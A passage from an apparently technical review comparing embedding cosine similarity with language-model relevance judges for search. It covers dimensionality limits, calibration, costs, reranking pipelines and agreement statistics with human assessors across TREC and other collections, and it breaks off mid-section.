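Their theorem assumes vectors of length 1 and a minimum gap, 2γ, between the lowest score inside the set and the highest score outside it. The proof has three steps:

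1. Queries for two different sets must put different documents on top by that gap, which forces their vectors to be at least 2γ apart.
2. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
3. In d dimensions, the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones, so the number of sets cannot exceed this figure.

With 100 documents there are 4,950 pairs. For γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of real models, 11^d must be at least 4,950, so the number of dimensions d must be at least 4. The requirement grows quickly with the set size k. For a million documents, pairs require at least 12 dimensions, while sets of 1,000 require at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

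The first version of the paper did not require a minimum gap, and without one the limit largely disappears. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, prove that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for cosine similarity to return every set of up to k documents, however many documents there are. But the gaps can be so small that slight errors in the vectors would change which documents are returned.

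The gap also has a ceiling. In a later version for the ICML conference, Wang and colleagues show that when the collection is much larger than k, the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. Setting this beside the theorem's requirements for a million documents shows a problem with the larger sets:

| Size of set (k) | Dimensions required for a gap of 0.2 | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
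| 2 | at least 12 | 0.71 |
| 10 | at least 52 | 0.32 |
| 100 | at least 425 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | at least 3,296 | 0.03 |

No number of dimensions can achieve a gap of 0.2 for sets of 100 or 1,000, so the two most alarming figures are lower bounds for an impossible target. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful figure, proving that a number of dimensions proportional to k × log n, where n is the number of documents, is enough to get close to the best possible gap. Making the collection a thousand times larger therefore adds only a modest number of dimensions.

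Weller and colleagues also tested the limit numerically. They optimised vectors directly, without any text, to return every pair of documents, and added documents until the optimisation failed. A curve fitted to small cases suggests that 1,024 dimensions would no longer be enough at about 4 million documents, and 4,096 at about 250 million. The curve depends at least partly on the training method, which used the InfoNCE loss. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the exercise with a sigmoid loss, which compares each pair with a common threshold, the vectors needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

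### The LIMIT dataset and the replies to it

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test whether real models perform poorly on such sets. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, which is just enough to make over 1,000 different pairs.

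A person with a search box can do the task easily, and BM25, a standard keyword scorer, gets almost everything right. The embedding models found less than a fifth of the correct profiles, even in their top 100 results. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists 19% for Promptriever, 16% for GritLM and about 10% for Gemini Embeddings. On a small version with only the 46 profiles, no embedding model placed as many as 60% of the correct profiles in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes when given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt. But BM25's score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, compared with 39% for a Qwen3 embedding model.

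A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain these failures. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that with two correct profiles per query, five dimensions are enough for LIMIT. They attribute much of the problem to unfamiliar data, since few ordinary documents are long lists of unrelated items, and to a mismatch between how the model measures similarity and how the task defines it.

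The two groups disagree about whether training helps. Weller and colleagues trained one model on similar examples with different items, and it still found only 2.8% of the correct profiles in its top ten. S and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on part of LIMIT itself and raised this figure from about 1% to 40% on the remaining queries. Some of that gain probably came from learning which 46 profiles are ever correct, because the trained model found every correct profile within its top 50, and ten random picks from the 46 would find 22%. Another version, trained on queries that name two items, reached 57%. Training on LIMIT also made the model worse at finding text that is relevant in a different sense. Its recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, fell from 63% to 38%.

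Wikum and colleagues looked for the same pattern on ordinary collections. For each query, they used the known answers to compute a query vector that ranked the correct documents as high as possible, without changing the document vectors. On nearly all of 20 datasets, this vector could find at least 95% of the correct documents, counting only as many top results as there were correct documents. The exception was TREC-COVID, where the median query has 529 relevant documents, which fits the theory that large sets are harder to retrieve. The models' own query vectors rarely found 50% and often found less than 25%. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions, a trained Qwen3 model averaged 98% on the queries it had trained on and 25% on new ones. Vectors computed from the answers set an upper limit that is probably higher than a model could reach, but Wikum and colleagues accept that better training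 might narrow the gap.

So for most queries the document vectors have enough room, and the difficulty is learning where to put the query. Multi-vector models instead store a vector for each word or word fragment, rather than one per document, and match each part of the query with the closest part of the document. One such model scored 99.8% on new LIMIT queries after training. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) also constructs tasks in which single vectors need exponential size but multi-vector embeddings need only polynomial size.

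### Embeddings crowded into a cone

The third theoretical concern is anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to cluster in a narrow part of the space. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the model adds a third component of 3 to every vector, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine rises to 0.9. The shared component raises the score even though the texts are no more alike.

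*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when this matters, using 19 embedding models, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. For each model, Parupudi calculated the share of the variation among embeddings that is in the single most variable dimension. In GPT-2, a 2019 language model not trained for similarity, that share is 41%, and the cosine between two random sentences averages 0.996.

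In the nine models where one dimension accounted for more than 1% of the variation, other measures beat cosine. The best alternative raised the Spearman rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.055, from a low base of 0.324. One of the measures that beat cosine compares the rank order of the numbers in the two vectors, so a huge value counts only as the largest. In the other ten models, the best alternative gained just 0.001. That group includes most of the models trained for similarity, but training alone doesn't determine whether a model's embeddings are crowded. E5-Mistral was trained on cosine and its embeddings are still crowded, while those of a multilingual version of BERT, a plain language model, are not.

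Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variation from each crowded model's embeddings. The correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, which is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem. The datasets test whether two sentences are similar, paraphrases or logically connected, so the results may not transfer fully to queries and long documents.

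### Fixed thresholds and scores from different models

A model can rank texts well and still have a high baseline. Parupudi's measurements of random sentence pairs show how much the baseline varies among models trained for similarity:

| Model | Average cosine of two random sentences |
|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 |
| E5-large | 0.696 |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 |

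E5-large is not among the crowded models, and no other measure improves on cosine there by a useful margin. Yet with E5-large, a cosine cutoff of 0.5 would accept the average unrelated pair, while the same cutoff would be quite strict with all-mpnet-base. A score of 0.72 from E5-large is barely above its baseline, whereas 0.45 from all-mpnet-base is far above, so comparing the raw scores would make the weaker match look stronger. It makes more sense to compare how the two models rank the same documents.

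Even with a single model, a threshold that works for one query can fail for another. The InfoNCE loss only compares documents for the same query, so relevant documents may score around 0.8 for one query and 0.6 for another without any penalty. Bangachev and colleagues show that the sigmoid loss, by contrast, is lowest exactly when one threshold separates matches from non-matches for all queries, though this applies only to the training pairs.

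An older study of single words shows how a tuned threshold can hide such differences. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used BERT to compare the same word in two sentences and chose a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the best cutoff for judging its meaning the same. Among the most frequent words, people judged the meaning the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% of pairs met the cutoff. BERT was not trained on cosine, so modern retrieval models may not share this bias.

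The size of the collection also matters. S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow a bell curve, so about one in 32,000 would score more than four standard deviations above their average. A threshold set there would let through one or two irrelevant documents in a collection of 50,000, but about 280 in a collection of 8.8 million, perhaps far more than the number of relevant ones. Larger collections also make rankings worse. When S and colleagues added a million web passages to SciFact, a small scientific collection, recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20%.

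Raw cosines are therefore not calibrated, meaning that a given value does not correspond to a fixed chance that a document is relevant. Human labels can be used to calibrate them. Parupudi fitted an order-preserving curve that converts scores to labels, and the differences in average squared error between similarity measures shrank from 0.052 to 0.0025. Such a curve is specific to one model and one kind of data, and because it keeps the scores in the same order, it can't correct a ranking that puts the forum post above the pond passage.

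## Studies that score the same documents both ways

A grade of 2 from an LLM judge and a cosine similarity of 0.72 are on unrelated scales, so comparing them takes some care. To find out which scorer is better, researchers can have both rank the same documents and check the rankings against human labels, though the result is only as reliable as the labels. They can also correlate the two sets of scores, but this only shows how closely the scorers agree.

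### A draw on the TREC 2019 passages

Benescu and de Jong ran the most direct comparison, on 9,260 query-passage pairs that TREC assessors had labelled in 2019. They argued that LLM judges should have an advantage over embedding similarity, because a passage can answer a query without resembling it. Eight language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning off, graded each passage from 0 to 3. Two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-001 and the open nomic-embed-text, ranked the same passages by cosine similarity.

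The best LLM judges did about as well as the embedding models on nDCG. Benescu and de Jong recommend Gemini's embeddings as the best option overall. They show the scores only as a plot of distributions and report no significance test, so a more precise comparison isn't possible.

The comparison excludes two of the eight judges because of formatting. The prompt demanded a single number, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned something else for 7,473 pairs. In the published example, its response sensibly explains why a passage on humans and their environment doesn't define the term in the query, but gives no grade. One of the strongest models of its time is therefore missing from the comparison for reasons that have little to do with relevance.

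The coarse grades may also have hurt the language models. The 43 queries have about 215 labelled passages each, so with four grades, at least 54 passages must share a grade on an average query. Cosines have many decimal places and almost never tie. If a judge gives a 3 to four passages that people graded 3, 3, 1 and 0, their nDCG depends on how the software breaks the tie. It is 1.00 in the best order, 0.63 in the worst, and 0.83 on average in a random order.

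Benescu and de Jong don't say how they ordered tied passages. The method could matter, because in tests by Zhuang and colleagues, FLAN-UL2 ranked passages clearly better when its ties were broken by expected relevance. A similar gain might have put the LLM judges ahead instead of level.

The experiment also tests only part of a search engine's work. Both methods ranked passages that TREC's systems and classifier had already selected, so neither had to find relevant passages among the other 8.8 million.

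### Queries that need reasoning

Most of the 2019 queries are short factual questions, for which a relevant passage usually resembles the query. The BRIGHT benchmark contains harder queries. *QReason* (2026) reports that BRIGHT's 1,384 queries come from fields such as economics, mathematics and coding, and that the link between query and document is often implicit. For example, a reader may need to understand the underlying logic of a program to tell which document helps with a coding question.

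*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested using a language model to reorder an embedding model's top results. On BRIGHT, this raised nDCG@10 from 0.223 to 0.351. On BEIR, a collection of more conventional search tasks, the strong embedding model scored 0.631 alone and the best reordered version scored 0.603. So the tie on the TREC passages doesn't hold for every kind of query.

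Some of the gap on BRIGHT comes from how embedding models are trained. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists published scores of 0.145 for the keyword scorer BM25, 0.244 for ReasonIR-8B (an embedding model built for queries like BRIGHT's), and 0.272 for Seed-1.5-Embedding. These scores come from different set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable with El Assadi and colleagues' results.

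The same team also put entire collections of 82 to 415 documents in the prompt and asked ten language models to find the right one. Across six retrieval tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked a correct document first 64.5% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the best of 26 embedding models. It scored higher on five of the tasks and lower on legal statutes. This result may overstate the advantage of an ordinary LLM judge, which grades documents one at a time and so cannot compare them as a model that reads them all together can. The best models of each kind scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.8, when rating how similar two sentences are.

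Like embeddings, language models can also miss relevant text that is unlike the query. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test made up of such cases. For instance, a user might ask an assistant for a workout routine when the only clue to the user's age is in an old conversation about something else. For each query, Okite and colleagues chose the relevant conversations least similar to it and surrounded them with the most similar irrelevant ones.

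On the 895 hardest queries, a search by embedding similarity over 200 conversations placed a relevant one in its top ten less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini had the easier task of ranking only 30 conversations, and its recall in the top ten was 8%. Picking ten of the 30 at random would give at least 33%, so the model was ranking relevant conversations lower than chance would. Telling it to look beyond surface similarity raised recall to 12%. The same instruction raised Qwen-3.5-27B's recall from 13% to 35%, which is about chance level.

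This is an adversarial test, and many people would also say that an old chat isn't "relevant" to a workout request. Still, it is good evidence that replacing cosine similarity with a language model doesn't by itself remove the preference for texts on the same topic. The prompt has to explain what the documents are for, and even that may not be enough.

### Readers' letters in *Der Spiegel*

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, built a search tool for historians and tested it on 102,189 articles that the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979. For a query describing public hopes and fears about computers and automation, an embedding model retrieved 120 excerpts from readers' letters, spread across the three decades. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each excerpt from 1 to 10 using a detailed rubric. The rank correlation between the excerpts' cosine similarity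 to the query and their grades was only 0.275.

Two letters illustrate the difference. "Rationalisierer raus" ("Rationalisers out"), from 1956, had a cosine of 0.739, in the lowest quarter of the sample, but Gemini gave it a 9. It describes the fear that automatic operation would push out older workers, but its vocabulary is about "rationalisation", while the query's is about computerisation and automation. "Unter den schwarzen Kreuzen" ("Under the black crosses"), from 1953, shares more of the query's vocabulary, and its cosine of 0.762 was above the median, though just 0.023 higher than the first letter's. Gemini gave it only a 6 because it discusses technological progress in general terms.

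The narrow range of scores probably makes the correlation look weaker than it would be across the whole archive. The 120 letters were sampled because their cosines were high, so the cosines all lay between 0.733 and 0.808. Gemini gave 105 of the letters an 8 or more. When cosines differ this little, everything else that affects a grade probably obscures their effect.

A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. If r is the correlation over the full range and the sample has only a fraction u of the full spread in one score, then, assuming a linear relation with even scatter, the correlation in the sample is:

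r_sample = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.3, this comes to 0.28, so a fairly strong relationship across the archive could produce the weak one in the sample. The true values of r and u are unknown because nobody scored a random set of letters for comparison. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann acknowledge the problem and treat the sample figure as support for distinguishing similarity from relevance, not as a precise estimate.

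The two scorers also worked from different instructions. The embedding model got a description of the topic, while Gemini got a rubric that rewarded insight into people's hopes and fears, so some of the disagreement may come from the rubric rather than the scoring method. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of how models find the rules that apply to a task, includes a control for this, in which the same language model gets nearly the same set-up but is asked whether a rule is relevant instead of whether its condition is met. A similar control for the letters would have Gemini grade them using only the topic description.

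Even if we knew the correlation was exactly 0.27, we couldn't tell from it which score to trust. If the two scorers make independent errors, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with true relevance. A result of 0.27 could therefore mean that Gemini is perfect and cosine similarity is poor, that the reverse is true, or that both have a correlation of about 0.52 with true relevance. The two letters make the first explanation seem more plausible than the second, but Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann picked them as illustrations, and they caution that Gemini's grade is not ground truth. Deciding between the explanations would require historians' own grades for the 120 letters.

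Language model scores can also correlate weakly with keyword scores. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), the relevance probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B had rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 with BM25 scores on two older test collections.

### Choosing an embedding model for job matching

An LLM judge can also help to choose between embedding models, whose raw scores are not comparable. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Candidate–Job Matching*, used one this way for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They compared an existing French set-up based on MPNet with Google's EmbeddingGemma, which used English versions of the same kinds of text. They also trained a version of EmbeddingGemma on North American job–résumé pairs with an InfoNCE-type loss. GPT-4.1 then rated each candidate retrieved for the French jobs separately, on a scale from 0 to 100, with no indication of which model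 had retrieved them.

| | MPNet | EmbeddingGemma | EmbeddingGemma, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the system's own match score | 59.3 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Candidates with own score of 60 or more | 38.3% | 6.2% | 95.0% |
| Candidates GPT-4.1 rated above 60 | 78% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Candidates GPT-4.1 rated above 80 | 35% | 43.8% | 45.6% |

By the system's own score, the extra training greatly improved the results, and MPNet was better than the untrained EmbeddingGemma. GPT-4.1's ratings barely changed with training and were lowest for MPNet. The rise in the system's own score is roughly what one would expect if training increased the cosines of nearly everything the model retrieves. A recruiter who kept a cutoff of 60 would go from rejecting almost every candidate to accepting almost every one, even though the candidates' quality had hardly changed.

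The paper describes this score as a fusion of the vector ranking and the keyword ranking, but a formula that uses only ranks couldn't rise for almost all candidates at once, so the raw cosine presumably enters the score too. Consistent with that, Yashwant and colleagues attribute the rise to higher cosines for matching pairs.

GPT-4.1's ratings are better evidence than the system's own score, but still not strong. GPT-4.1 rated the candidates each model retrieved, so the three groups are not the same people. Its prompt says to credit transferable skills and be lenient about a few missing requirements, which a recruiter filling a regulated trade might not do. No recruiter checked the ratings. The improvement over MPNet also came from changing both the model and the way the text was prepared, so the new embedding model may not explain all of the improvement.

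Choosing a model this way assumes that the judge's errors affect the competing models about equally. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) concludes that this is roughly true within a dataset. But on one of its four collections, it reports a judge bias in nDCG of 30% for one embedding model and 76% for another, a difference that could easily change which model ranks first.

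### What the two methods cost

Benescu and de Jong give prices of $0.15 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for Gemini's embeddings, and $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1. The difference in cost is much larger in practice than these prices suggest, because an LLM judge has to reread the instructions and the passage for every query.

Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, and the instructions and query add another 500. Embedding all 8.8 million passages in the TREC collection would have a one-time cost of about $130. Having GPT-5.1 grade them all would cost about $6,600 in input tokens for each query. Discounts for repeated text would reduce this, but not by enough to make grading every passage practical.

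El Assadi and colleagues measured costs over their whole benchmark of 37 tasks, of which only six are retrieval:

| Model | Type | Correct document ranked first | Cost of all 37 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 64.5% | $154 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Language model | 62.4% | $103 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Language model | 60.4% | $34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Language model | 53.3% | $3 |
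| Octen-8B | Embedding | 56.0% | $0.11 |
| Jina-v5-Nano | Embedding | 47.4% | $0.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 1,431 times as much as Octen-8B, though the ratio ranges from 338 to 2,424 under other assumptions about hardware and prices. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B achieved most of the gain over embedding models, beating all of them on retrieval at under a quarter of Gemini's cost. Reasoning accounted for 28 to 81% of the cost of the models that used it, but four of the six models tested with less or no reasoning retrieved documents at least as well as they did with more.

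### Embeddings first, then a language model

Because of these costs, the usual compromise is to have embeddings pick perhaps 100 candidates and a language model grade or reorder only those. El Assadi and colleagues spent $10 to $30 per benchmark to reorder the top 100 results. The cheaper of their two Qwen models reached an nDCG@10 of 0.336 on BRIGHT for $10, not far below the 0.351 achieved for $30.

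The second stage can still be slow. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that finds the scientific papers behind claims on social media. The system's language model, Qwen2.5-14B, took about 11 hours to process 6,076 queries on two graphics processors, or 6.5 seconds per query.

A second stage can only choose from what the first stage passes on, a limit that researchers call bounded recall. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, shows both stages separately. For each of 99 tasks, the system takes the five past cases with the highest cosines and asks a language model to choose the most closely related one. The researchers tried two ways of summarising the cases:

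| Tasks out of 99 | First summary format | Second summary format |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine is the right case | 65 | 62 |
| Right case is among the top five | 83 | 78 |
| Language model chooses the right case | 66 | 68 |

With the first format, the language model got one more task right than picking the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. Five of its replies were unreadable, so the system used the cosine choice for those. With the second format, the model got six more right than cosine. A perfect judge shown the same candidates could have got 83 right with the first format and 78 with the second. Eight of the second format's misses were cases missing from the index because the summarising step had failed.

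HistoRAG shows what embedding search can miss in a real archive. When Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched with computing terms from the 1970s, none of the top 50 excerpts came from the 1950s, when writers still called a computer an *Elektronenhirn*, or electronic brain. In another search, the embedding stage returned only 21 of the 163 readers' letters that a keyword search had found. An exploratory round of LLM grading suggested that most of the other 142 were highly relevant too. Retrieving an equal number of excerpts from each period ensures that the 1950s are represented, but it does not solve the problem of the missed letters.

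The letters that a pipeline misses are also a biased sample. Benescu and de Jong point out that a pipeline still fails on documents that are relevant but not similar to the query, which are the ones for which a language model would be most useful. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes the same problem with "bridge documents", which supply an intermediate step in an argument and are only indirectly related to the question. If such a document ranks 300th by cosine similarity and the language model reads only the top 100, the model never judges it.

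Systems that answer questions from retrieved text often discard candidates whose cosine similarity falls below a fixed cutoff, although a given cosine value has no fixed meaning. *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption* (2026) tested several cutoffs on 2,606 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, which had answered 23.75% correctly at the original setting. Relative to that accuracy, a cutoff of 0.78 produced a 1.7% improvement, while a cutoff of 0.88, only 0.10 higher, produced a 71.3% drop, leaving about 7% of answers correct.

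A language model can instead filter documents by a criterion stated in words. *AuthorityBench* (2026) prompts language models to judge a document's relevance separately from its utility, meaning whether it would help produce a correct answer. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) uses a small Gemma model as a final filter on papers already ranked by other methods. It runs the filter on seven orderings of the papers and keeps any paper the model selects at least once. This loses fewer good papers because of the order they appear in, but lets more marginal ones through.

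Giving the language model better candidates also improves the final ranking. On a 0-to-100 measure of how near the top the right paper appears, the SciClaimSeekers system scored 60.7 when the language model reordered keyword results and 64.4 when it reordered a mix of keyword and embedding results. Before reordering, the mixed results were only 1.5 points better than the keyword results, so the language model moved up the right papers that the first stage had found but ranked too low.

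The language model can also influence the search itself. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) examines a method that links similar documents in a graph. When the second stage rates a document highly, the system adds its neighbours to the candidates, so a document that is unlike the query can still get in if it resembles a good one. *Beyond Sequential Reranking* (2025) found that a related method works about as well from a poor starting point, even with no initial comparison between query and documents, although it then needs more calls to the model. Here the embeddings measure only how similar documents are to each other, and the second stage alone decides whether they are relevant to the query.

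## Agreement with human judges in test collections and at a search engine

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by having it relabel documents that people have already judged. They can then compare the two sets of labels by document, by query, or by the ranking of search systems that each set produces. An LLM judge can mislabel many documents and still rank the systems much as human judges do, because many of its errors cancel out when scores are averaged. Anyone reporting that a model "agrees with humans" therefore needs to state whether the agreement is on documents, queries, or system rankings.

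The earliest results already showed low agreement on individual labels but high agreement on system rankings. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and another chatbot, YouChat, soon after ChatGPT came out. On yes-or-no labels, the models' kappas with TREC's assessors were only 0.26 to 0.40. Yet *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) recounts that when GPT-3.5 reassessed all the runs from a 2021 TREC evaluation, the resulting ranking of systems had a tau of 0.86 with the human one. Faggioli and colleagues still argued against dropping human assessors, mainly because search systems serve people, so people have to decide what is useful. They also worried about unknown biases and about language models grading each other's output.

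Thomas and colleagues then used a stronger model, GPT-4, with longer prompts on TREC's 2004 Robust collection. They were much more optimistic, concluding that the model was about as accurate as human labellers.

### Single labels

Thomas and colleagues sampled 1,000 highly relevant, 1,000 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant documents. Kappa between the model's yes-or-no labels and the human judges' labels was 0.64 with the best of their 32 prompts and 0.20 with the worst. In an earlier experiment, people rejudged 120 documents from the same collection, with kappas of 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers and 0.58 for workers in a controlled lab.

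With the best prompt, GPT-4 was stricter than the assessors, labelling 44% of the sample irrelevant compared with their 33%. When it labelled a document relevant, the assessors agreed 94% of the time.

That 94% depends heavily on the sample, in which two thirds of the documents were relevant. Among all the documents that TREC's assessors labelled, fewer than 6% were. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 accepted about 79% of the relevant documents and 10% of the irrelevant ones. At the same rates, the full set of 311,410 labels would look roughly like this:

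| | GPT-4: relevant | GPT-4: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Human: relevant | 13,700 | 3,700 |
| Human: not relevant | 29,700 | 264,300 |

Only about a third of the documents that GPT-4 called relevant would then be relevant, and kappa would drop from 0.64 to about 0.40. These figures are approximate because highly relevant documents are much rarer in the full set than in the sample. The judge is equally good in both cases, so kappa on a balanced sample is a poor predictor of kappa on a whole pool.

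Published kappas for whole pools are lower. Farzi and Dietz list kappas for GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt on three TREC collections. These were 0.42 to 0.50 when grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant, and 0.31 to 0.36 on all four grades.

At TREC's 2024 evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation, GPT-4o graded passages more generously than the human assessors. Upadhyay and colleagues report that, for the 27 queries that people labelled in full, assessors gave a grade of 0 to an average of 172 passages per query, while GPT-4o gave it to 108. Both gave a 3 to 263 passages, but GPT-4o also gave a 3 to another 384 that the assessors graded 2.

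Some of these disagreements arise from different readings of the query or the passage. For *what change did marius make in the roman empire*, one passage was a set of clues that described Marius accurately without naming him. GPT-4o graded it 3 and the assessor graded it 0. Human annotators disagreed in much the same way about passages that call a goldfish "it". For a query about disposing of electronic devices, GPT-4o gave a 3 to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, and the assessor gave it a 0. For *why are cancer rates higher on the east coast*, one assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, but GPT-4o gave it a 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agree with GPT-4o.

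### Newer judges and Portuguese documents

*NormasTCU* tested three models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 judged 812 pairs of queries and legal documents, which four experts from Brazil's federal audit court had graded from 0 to 2. The models' weighted kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, below the 0.55 to 0.73 among the experts. Kappas among the models, including the same model with two prompts, were 0.63 to 0.91. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the experts'.

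The documents on which the experts were unanimous are the most informative, because differences of interpretation can't explain a model's errors there. With a prompt that asked only for a grade, the results were:

| Experts' unanimous grade | Documents | DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed | GPT-5-mini agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (irrelevant) | 360 | 77% | 51% |
| 2 (relevant) | 66 | 71% | 85% |

GPT-5-mini gave a positive grade to nearly half of the documents that every expert had rejected. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the experts had helped to curate the collection and saw each document's title and summary, while the models got only the main text. Still, a missing summary seems unlikely to make so many irrelevant documents look relevant.

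Fernandes and Pereira had similar results with Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its weighted kappa was 0.52 on the same legal collection and 0.65 on a collection of legislative proposals, also labelled by experts. It reached 0.68 and 0.82 on two further collections, but language models had produced the reference labels for both, so these figures reflect agreement between models more than agreement with people. An expert reviewed and confirmed the labels in the second of these collections, but reviewers may tend to accept a plausible label when they see it first.

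The direction of Jev's errors also differed between collections. On the audit court's documents, it graded 283 pairs higher than the experts did and 84 lower. On the legislative proposals, it graded 1,265 pairs higher and 1,618 lower. So a correction for generous grading that works on one collection could make the labels worse on another.

### Which queries cause disagreement

Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, looked for patterns in the disagreements between language models and human assessors. They used labels that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1 gave to the TREC passages of 2019 and 2020. They embedded each query-passage pair, grouped similar pairs into clusters, and measured how well each model agreed with the assessors within each cluster. They counted a query as unstable if its passages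 had high agreement in one cluster and low agreement in another.

They then examined the ten most unstable queries in each collection. Many were about a definition or a policy, or contained an ambiguous term. For a query on Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, the assessors accepted passages about Medicare's coverage of CPAP and BiPAP, two kinds of breathing support, but the models rejected them. For *nonconformity in earth science*, the models confused the geological term with social nonconformity. GPT-4o and Gemini mostly erred on these queries by missing relevant passages, although GPT-4o's ratings were too high overall at TREC 2024.

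This is a useful list of cases to check, but it doesn't show that definition queries are harder for models in general. Mohtadi and Demartini don't report how common definition queries are among the queries that caused no trouble. They also measure instability as the gap between a query's best and worst clusters, which will tend to be larger for queries spread over many small clusters.

Their measure of agreement also has a weakness. They chose Gwet's AC1 over kappa because kappa falls towards zero when nearly all the labels in a cluster are the same. For yes-or-no labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of documents that the two labellers call relevant. In the earlier example of 100 documents, where the human called 20 relevant and the machine 35, q is 0.275 and AC1 is 0.58, compared with a kappa of 0.39. But the machine that calls every document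 irrelevant gets a higher AC1, 0.76, even though its labels don't depend on what the documents contain.

Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same set of labels. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge that checks answers about news articles against a rubric. It matched TREC's assessors on 86.7% of labels, which gives a kappa of 0.50 but an AC1 of 0.85.

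### Single queries

Search developers often want to know which queries their system handles worst. Thomas and colleagues ranked the 250 Robust queries by difficulty, first using human labels and then using GPT-4's. Tau was only 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the measure of search quality, so the two rankings put about 28% of pairs of queries in opposite orders. They agreed on the worst query under two of the three measures. Many queries have similar scores, so small errors can move a query far up or down the ranking. A developer who worked through the ten worst queries on GPT-4's list would miss some of the ten worst by human labels.

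Upadhyay and colleagues measured how well the labels rank systems on one query at a time. On nDCG@20, the average tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.55, which means about 22% of system pairs were in the wrong order. When they averaged each system's scores over all 27 queries before ranking, tau was 0.89, with under 6% of pairs in the wrong order.

They also repeated the ranking with random subsets of the queries, and tau rose steadily with the number of queries:

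| Queries averaged | Mean tau on nDCG@20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 0.81 |
| 27 | 0.89 |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that about ten queries can give reasonable rankings. That seems optimistic, since a tau of 0.77 means that more than one pair in nine is in the wrong order. The single-query result also depends on the measure. Tau was 0.77 with nDCG@100 and 0.83 with recall in the top 100, which ignores the order of the results. The labels are therefore better at showing whether a system found the relevant passages than whether it put the best ones first.

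### Whole systems

On the Robust collection, the ranking of 110 runs based on GPT-4's labels had a tau of 0.77 to 0.86 with the ranking based on human labels. Thomas and colleagues compare this with the 0.94 that Voorhees found between rankings based on different human assessors, though she used other data and only 33 runs. They report that the top three runs were the same under all the measures they tried.

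A high tau doesn't require good labels, as Farzi and Dietz's tests of the UMBRELA prompt on other models show. These are the figures for TREC's 2023 data, with 25 queries and 35 systems:

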